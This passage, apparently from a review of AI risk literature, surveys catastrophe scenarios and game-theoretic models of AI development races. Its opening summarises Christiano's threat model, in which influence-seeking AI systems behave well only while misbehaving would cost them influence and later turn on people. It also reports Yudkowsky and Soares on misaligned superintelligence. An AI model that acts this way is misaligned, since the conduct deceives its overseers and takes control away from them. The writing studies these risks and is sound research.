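The scenario he called a "whimper" arises because machine learning is best at pursuing goals people can easily measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage victims from making them. People correct such problems for a while, but eventually the economy and government become too complicated for them to follow. Many people are getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Some countries do slow down, but because others are competing with them, they fall behind economically and militarily.

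The other ending is a "bang". Training may favour systems that seek influence, because they have a good reason to perform well. They behave well as long as misbehaving would reduce their influence. That changes once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack makes a few of them go wrong, which adds to the disruption and sets off others. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction". This is close to collapse in the strict sense, except that the survivors would have to rebuild among powerful AI systems they probably couldn't get rid of.

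Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one of them, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web is a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it carries on whichever agents perform its parts. If one company refuses to automate its management, a competitor can take its customers, and the web keeps growing. But if each company's AI really served its shareholders, it isn't clear at what point the companies would start using resources against them.

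Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop these ideas much more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but that it may matter even more that economies and states have always needed people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil instead of taxes need their citizens less, and they tend to be less responsive to them.

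AI would remove the need for people if it did their work better and more cheaply, and competition would push firms and governments to use it. People would also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a great success.

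This competition is mainly among the users of AI. Even if developers stopped racing, firms and armies would still have reasons to hand more decisions to existing systems.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may fail to rescue another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an allowance. People could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, so they would have less power over it when they most needed that power.

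People might end up rich but with very little say in anything. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they describe the step to extinction only in general terms.

### Who would still be in charge?

The most serious objection is that somebody would own all these machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a partly sympathetic critic, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people could lose their influence, but a small elite would gain it. The critic counts only dozens of people at the head of the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would foresee their own loss of power and have every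 reason to cooperate to prevent it. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment.

Defenders of the argument answer that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. This comparison only partly supports their case, because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another. If powerful people were about to lose everything to AI, there might well be a fight that everyone noticed.

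*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. That is a good reason for optimism about the early stages, but it assumes people keep enough power to act on what they learn. And if a few dozen people kept control, billions of others would still have none.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues portray society as too passive. They describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and very little that would slow the process. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries would also respond differently, with the European Union perhaps protecting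 its workers better than the United States.

These examples show that people resist, but it is much less clear that they succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a country that successfully resisted would still have to compete with those that didn't. He also expects resistance to bring conflict between people who depend on the AI economy and people it has pushed out. Such conflict would make a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely and a violent break more likely, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

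### Crises that feed each other

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Accumulative risk is closer to what most people would call a collapse.

Her scenario is set in 2035. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust in the media and government. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and AI has filled the financial system with products that are hard to tell from sound investments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down the weakened markets, and riots break out among people who no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy at home to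 organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This reasonably explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example because economies recovered from it. Connections between regions can also aid recovery, since the continents that still have electricity could help the others.

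Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar worry from different assumptions in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. Someone who rejects nearly all the premises of AI 2027 could accept these assumptions.

A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In Bales's version, this happens mainly because AI harms weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated cyberattacks use up money and attention, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can shield themselves from a lot of this, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation also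 makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

Some invented numbers show how much the total harm depends on the strength of these effects. If each unit of harm leads to another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or twice the original harm. If each round is 90 per cent as large as the last, the total is ten times the original. If the rounds don't shrink, the total has no limit. Nobody has measured the real figure, which could determine whether the result is a bad decade or a catastrophe.

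Bales sees three main ways for a polycrisis to end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is too weak to resist. He discusses collapse mostly in passing, noting that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. He claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately sets aside ways AI might help. That omission is the model's main weakness as a forecast. AI can find security flaws for defenders as well as attackers, and an early disaster might lead to rules that prevent a later one.

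A race between developers plays a small part in either account, because much of the fraud, surveillance and propaganda would probably happen even if only one company sold the technology.

### Failure without a race

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, even if its developer were careful and had no rivals.

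Yudkowsky and Soares start from the problem that many different goals can produce good behaviour during training. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals, they argue, would serve those goals better by using the world's resources for something other than keeping people alive. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but if their methods fail the first time they are used on a system that could overpower them, they might not get another chance.

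One reply is that progress may be gradual enough for developers to learn from. Christiano noted that training slowly modifies systems that already do roughly the right thing, so influence-seeking might not get started while they are still simple. But he also thought this could fail, because once a system is sophisticated, a slightly stronger desire for influence may improve its score as much as a better understanding of its task. The disagreement is largely about whether developers can learn what they need to know about stronger systems from weaker ones.

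If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the race matters mainly because it makes people less willing to stop before building a superintelligence. They want an international halt, and a careful race would not satisfy them.

### An agreed delay

If neither the United States nor China wants to slow down alone, they could try to do it together. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, set out a plan for this in *AI 2040*. The plan, called "Plan A", is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

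Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls the joint regulatory regime its "linchpin".

Verification relies mostly on tracking computing power, because large data centres are much easier to find than software. Countries declare their AI chips, fit monitoring equipment and let foreign inspectors in. The rules limit what developers may do with very large clusters of chips. Research has to be public, which lets each side see what the other has discovered and gives companies less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. Regulators also steer developers towards progress that comes from larger training runs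 instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Enforcement depends partly on the threat that cheating will lead to the destruction of computing power.

Plan A lets AI progress continue slowly. One argument for this is that a secret project gains less when everyone else is improving too. If everyone else stopped, a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips might eventually give its owner a decisive lead.

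In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the inspections could work in time. The plan needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By the project's own assessment, many of the necessary tools don't exist yet, and work on several hasn't started or is behind schedule. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Each side would also have to trust the other's first declaration and believe that the inspectors weren't spies. Friedman adds that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is central to the problem.

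Even 99 per cent leaves a gap. If the world had, hypothetically, 50 million advanced AI chips, the missing 1 per cent would be half a million. The danger would depend on what a secret project could do with them, and public research might increase it. If someone published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, counting data centres would be of little use. Defenders of the plan reply that most progress in algorithms has itself depended on a lot of computing power.

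Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, thinks the plan's biggest assumption is that two powers that deeply mistrust each other will cooperate. Both would have to let outsiders monitor some of their most important strategic assets. Buteau also thinks the deal would break down politically if a few firms kept the profits while everyone else lived with the disruption, so he considers the plan's payments to citizens essential to the agreement.

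In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. The treaty may have stopped the race to superintelligence by then, but most people would rely on those payments from the state for their income, while the state would hardly need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this situation.

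## Mathematical models of rivals who trade safety for speed

Scenario writers choose how much each side fears losing, whereas economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate how much safety a developer would give up if it weighed its chance of winning against the risk of disaster. These mathematical models assume that caution slows development, so they can't prove that racing makes developers careless, but they can show how strong the effect would be if the assumption is right, and what would weaken it.

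### One race and one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c (its talent and resources), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its progress is scored as c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

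A team's enmity, e, is how much it minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. It therefore doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e)s. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, because it starts Δ behind, and its payoff would then be about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

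s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e. If it chose a higher one, the follower would do better by overtaking. Safety can't exceed 1, so Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's choice as Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower gets 0.2 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.4) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If e is 1, the same lead leaves the leader's safety at 0.2 and the chance of disaster at 80 per cent. To be completely safe, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 when e is 0.5, and a lead of 1 when e is 1.

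The percentages themselves mean very little, because nobody knows how much safety a real AI company would gain from each month of delay. The pattern is more useful because it supports the point by Askell and colleagues that a front-runner with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners. It also suggests that the same lead improves safety less when the rivals hate each other more.

Enmity may be easier to change than the size of a lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise that the winner will give away a fixed share of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less, because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. If all the firms value the donations as much as their own success, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example above, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and the leader's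 safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But they assume the winner keeps its promise, and they acknowledge that a company that rich might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### More teams and more information

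To calculate an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking. They also vary what the teams know. The table uses their formulas with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
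| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, since the best two are likely to be closer together. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With a maximum capability of 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

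Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information could make the race more dangerous. A strong team that knows only its own strength will be careful, because it expects to win. If it learns that a rival is almost as strong, it cuts safety to stay ahead. But sharing information doesn't always increase the danger. With maximum strength and enmity both set at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent when two teams know each other's strength, compared with 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

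The harm from information also depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the difference in scores multiplied by a number, m, which they call decisiveness. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and about 98 per cent at m = 20.

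More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Public information about capabilities makes rivals compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. For most races, then, they find public information safer than each side knowing only its own capability, which reverses the earlier warning. AI research involves a fair amount of luck, which makes a race less decisive. But if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into an unbeatable one, the race would be very decisive and secrecy might be safer.

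Both of these models leave out time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that keep learning and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble, since cutting corners is its only chance of winning. The danger falls if it catches up, so a tied race can be safer than one with a narrow lead, a possibility Armstrong's formula doesn't allow for.

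The model also shows how better safety research can increase the total risk. If a dangerous version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have avoided it may decide to use it. A large enough improvement in safety still reduces the total risk.

### A race of many rounds

A company can change its level of caution during a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, in each of which a player chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe has a small cost and moves the player forward at speed 1. Unsafe has no cost and moves the player at a higher speed, v, but a player who always chooses it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Players receive a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Inspectors may also catch an Unsafe player, who then earns nothing in that round.

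Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Players in the simulated population of 100 tend to imitate whoever is earning more rather than calculate the best strategy, so successful strategies spread. Researchers have since tried a version of this game with human volunteers.

When the prize is close and much larger than anything else, it is fairly easy to compare the strategies. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone being safe therefore pays better if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

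p > 1 − 1/v.

Safety spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition:

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 comes from dividing an unsafe player's total winnings against both types of rival by a safe player's. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A safe player wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5.

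If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are risks of 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, players choose to be safe without being forced, so regulation adds little. Between 33 and 78 per cent, players would all earn more by being safe but end up unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that players earn more by taking the risk and that forcing them to be safe would do harm. With five competitors instead of two, the upper boundary rises to about 94 per cent, because one unsafe player can beat all the safe ones.

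The advice changes if the prize is a long way off. Players then gain mainly from each round's benefits, and those who start safely and copy their rivals do well. With the costs and benefits in Han and colleagues' illustrations, and no inspectors, this copying strategy beats constant risk-taking once p exceeds 25 per cent, but players are better off all being safe only above 50 per cent. Between those figures players can be too cautious, so Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking and relax the monitoring.

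That recommendation makes sense for a setback that ruins a product, but not for the collapse of civilisation. In this model, players lose only their winnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a safe player suffers from its unsafe rival's disaster. When the prize is close, the boundaries stay the same, because a safe player who has already lost the race has little left to lose. The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If the disaster could kill billions of people, a 30 per cent chance of it would far outweigh the benefit of working one and a half times as fast, and almost all of the zone where regulation does harm would disappear.

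The model also assumes that every player is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the players in networks instead. When every player had the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. When a few players had many rivals and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common and regulation less necessary. Regulators could also influence the whole population through a well-connected minority. This is encouraging for the wider technology industry, but the leading AI companies are a small group who all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

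### The prisoner's dilemma, and when the race isn't one

The race that Askell and colleagues describe is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Whether an AI race has this structure depends on how the danger compares with the advantage of being first. In an invented example, two careful developers each get a payoff of 10. If only one hurries, it gains 4 and its rival loses 4, but its haste also creates a danger that lowers both payoffs. If both hurry, the danger lowers each payoff by 1 more than if only one did. The table gives one developer's payoff.

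| | If the rival is careful | If the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **First hasty developer costs each side 3** | | |
| Being careful | 10 | 3 |
| Hurrying | 11 | 6 |
| **First hasty developer costs each side 5** | | |
| Being careful | 10 | 1 |
| Hurrying | 9 | 4 |

At a cost of 3, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 6, although each would get 10 if neither hurried.

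At a cost of 5, each developer prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so mutual care is an equilibrium. A race is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to hurry gets 4 by hurrying and only 1 by being careful. This is a coordination game, and the hard part is trust. If each developer could be sure the other would be careful, both would keep an agreement without having to make a sacrifice or fear punishment.

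*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarises a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. A bigger potential disaster would then make a race easier to avoid. Tan thinks this may be true before a race begins, but not once it is under way.

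### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan's model covers the last decision in the race, when two rivals could each deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other becomes the follower. The AGI is worth V if it is aligned, which happens with probability π. If it isn't aligned, it costs each of them D. Deployment costs I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. Their payoffs are:

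Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. The rival prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D.

Suppose the AGI has an even chance of being aligned, deployment costs 1, the winner takes the whole prize V, and the loss from catastrophe, D, is 10. The rivals prefer leading to following once V is above 2. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 12, because the expected gain has to cover both the deployment cost and an expected loss of 5 from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If V is 8, for example, the leader expects 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 and the follower expects −5, so each rival prefers to lead even though it expects a loss.

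If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −47 and the follower −50, so leading would still be better by 3. The threshold for preferring to lead stays at 2, while the threshold for deployment to be worthwhile rises from 12 to 102. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe deters nobody and only widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy against their own interests.

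The race gets worse if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. If a developer believes that its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 per cent, leading also reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It is worth 1 when D is 10 and 10 when D is 100, so in this case a greater catastrophe does affect the decision, by making the race faster. The same equation implies that a developer who thought its rival was safer would hold back, but people who have started an AI company probably rarely think that.

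Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. A "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone without destroying civilisation, wouldn't change the payoffs either unless it led to new rules. Tan proposes two ways to change them.

One proposal is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy an AGI without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the deposit would have to be twice D. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of global ruin, although a smaller deposit would still help.

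The other is to share the prize. With the figures above, the follower would have to get about 45 per cent of it for the rivals to wait as long as society would want. If the prize were split equally, neither would have any reason to go first.

Inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from the finish, because each could see that the other wasn't about to deploy. But they might set off a sprint at the end, when the side that was behind could see that it was about to lose. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

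### Two firms that can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a much more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, at least for dangerous races. After several heads of AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026, they asked when firms that care only about profit would adopt it voluntarily.

In their model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, choosing anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI is no further along than safety research. Once it is ahead, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster that may rise as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

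A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, with time measured in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 per cent a year. If both pace, moving at the speed of safety research, their profits grow at 10 per cent a year. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's growth rate by 10 percentage points, which is (1 − g)(α − β), but it avoids the hazard. A constant hazard of 10 per cent a year reduces expected profits at 10 per cent a year, which exactly cancels the extra growth from racing. If the hazard is any higher, both firms have higher expected profits when they pace.

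The full payoffs confirm this. For firms that start level with each other and with safety research, let current profit be 1, the discount rate r and the hazard of racing λ. Then

Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

and the first is larger exactly when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). With a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth about 6.7 if the hazard is 5 per cent and about 3.3 if it is 20 per cent. If the hazard rises over time, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

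A 10 per cent cutoff puts everyone else at great risk. At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, just below the cutoff, the two firms would still earn more by racing, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 59 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

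### When pacing is stable

Even if both firms would earn more by pacing, each may still race because it expects the other to. Whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium depends on a second cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the two cutoffs are 10 and 15 per cent a year.

- **Effective hazard below 10 per cent:** racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not. Either firm could abandon the pacing arrangement and earn more, whatever its rival did.
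- **From 10 to 15 per cent:** both are equilibria. Firms that expect pacing will pace and firms that expect a race will race, although both would prefer to pace.
- **Above 15 per cent:** pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not. The leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

The difference between the cutoffs comes from β. When the firms slow down together, each gives up some growth of its own but suffers less from its rival's progress. A leader that slows down alone doesn't get this benefit, so it will do so only if the danger is greater.

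Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms can enforce pacing with a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other does, but if either starts racing, both race forever. In the middle range, the threat is believable because a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race too.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2 and 3 per cent.

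However, this requires the firms to start reasonably close to the level of safety research. If AI is already far ahead of it, a pause means a long wait without growth, and the danger continues because the dangerous systems still exist. For two tied firms with the figures above and a constant hazard of 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, the same firms that would have kept pace with safety research from a safe starting point will race indefinitely. An agreement to slow down may therefore get harder to reach the longer firms put it off.

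Secrecy can also undermine pacing. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice an acceleration for months. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the system. A firm that secretly races for one year while its rival paces at half speed gains half a year of full-speed progress on the rival before the rival can respond.

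Racing is an equilibrium with any delay. If the hazard is below 10 per cent, no firm would pace, whatever the delay, and if it is above 15 per cent, pacing can survive any delay. Between those levels, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Using the same figures, the limit is about 2.4 years if the hazard is 12 per cent, but only about six months if it is 10.5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, follow their internal progress and report it.

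### Why the two models disagree

Tan and Fudenberg and Koh agree that a disaster would hurt both rivals. They disagree about whether one rival's caution can prevent it.

In Tan's model, a side can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting. The only alternative to leading is following, which means that the other side deploys an equally dangerous system at that moment. The model has no outcome in which both keep waiting, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. Because waiting can avoid the catastrophe there, the threshold for attacking rises with the harm a nuclear war would do.

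We can connect the two cases with one more number, q, the probability that the rival deploys if you don't. Suppose that both sides get 0 if neither deploys. In the earlier example, with V at 8 and D at 10, deploying is worth −2 and waiting is worth −5q, so deploying is better only if q is above 40 per cent. If the disaster is ten times as bad, q has to be above 94 per cent. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if q is exactly 100 per cent, because at any lower value a large enough disaster would deter a rational developer.

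Tan's calculation also leaves out what a delay could achieve. In the model, more research time makes alignment more likely, but the comparison between leading and following holds the time of deployment fixed. Suppose the chance of alignment is 39 per cent after five years of research and 63 per cent after ten, which fits Tan's formula if researchers learn at a rate of 0.1 a year. If D is 100 and both sides wait the extra five years, each side's expected loss falls by about 24, and that reduction doesn't cancel out.

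Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down a little, wait to see what happens and speed up again if they have to. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that falls behind loses only some profit and keeps operating, whereas Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing.

Raising α to 2 and β to 1.8 keeps the difference between them at 0.2, so both firms are still better off if both pace when the hazard is above 10 per cent a year. But the upper cutoff, below which racing is also an equilibrium, rises from 15 to 100 per cent a year. Secrecy also matters much more. At a hazard of 20 per cent, the firms could sustain pacing with any delay under the lower values of α and β, but under the higher values they can't if the delay is longer than about six months. A bigger prize for the winner therefore doesn't remove the reason to cooperate, but it makes cooperation much harder to sustain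 when the firms mistrust each other.

The most important assumption in practice is probably how the rival will respond. If a company is sure that its competitors will go ahead regardless, Tan's logic applies however terrible the outcome might be. If it thinks they would slow down too, and could check that they had, the danger becomes a reason for restraint. Complete certainty that rivals will go ahead is hard to justify when they can talk, watch each other and change course. It becomes easier to justify as the number of rivals grows, since one defector may be enough. If five rivals each have an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 per cent.

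Both models also assume that the players know how dangerous their systems are. Real developers have to guess, and they disagree widely. If the true hazard of racing were 20 per cent a year but two firms believed it was 5 per cent, they would race in Fudenberg and Koh's model even though pacing would be in their interests. A warning shot that corrected their mistake could stop the race, whereas in Tan's model it would either change nothing or make each side hurry to protect the world from the other.

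## Experiments with people and AI models playing race games

Mathematical models of races assume that rivals calculate their payoffs correctly or copy whoever is earning most, but real people might do neither. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play a version of the many-round race that Han and colleagues had modelled.

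### A race for two pounds

The volunteers came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each played a company competing against one other company. In every round both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe also earned about a point more than Safe in each round.

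A winner who had made Unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind faced no risk of a setback.

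The table shows how many points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. The last column gives the share of people's choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

| Risk cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
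| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Under the 10 per cent cap, a player who always plays Unsafe earns more, whatever the rival does. Under the higher caps, a player who has to stick to one choice faces a coordination game, in which both players earn far more if both play Safe.

People still chose Unsafe more than half the time under the higher caps. That wasn't always foolish, because they could change their choice each round. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race under the 60 per cent cap, that move carries a risk of less than 7 per cent.

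### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap. They also expected choices to depend on each person's willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand by asking people to pick one of six gambles.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent had no significant effect on people's choices, although it cut the expected earnings of two Unsafe players by three quarters. Appetite for risk didn't predict people's choices either. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect of the higher cap, but a large one looks unlikely. This result fits poorly with models in which greater danger makes rivals more careful.

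Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe choices were more common in this condition, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison (a chart caption in the paper states it the wrong way round). But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent condition and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. A fuller analysis, which accounts for nationality and for paired players influencing each other, finds no significant difference.

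### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main results come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

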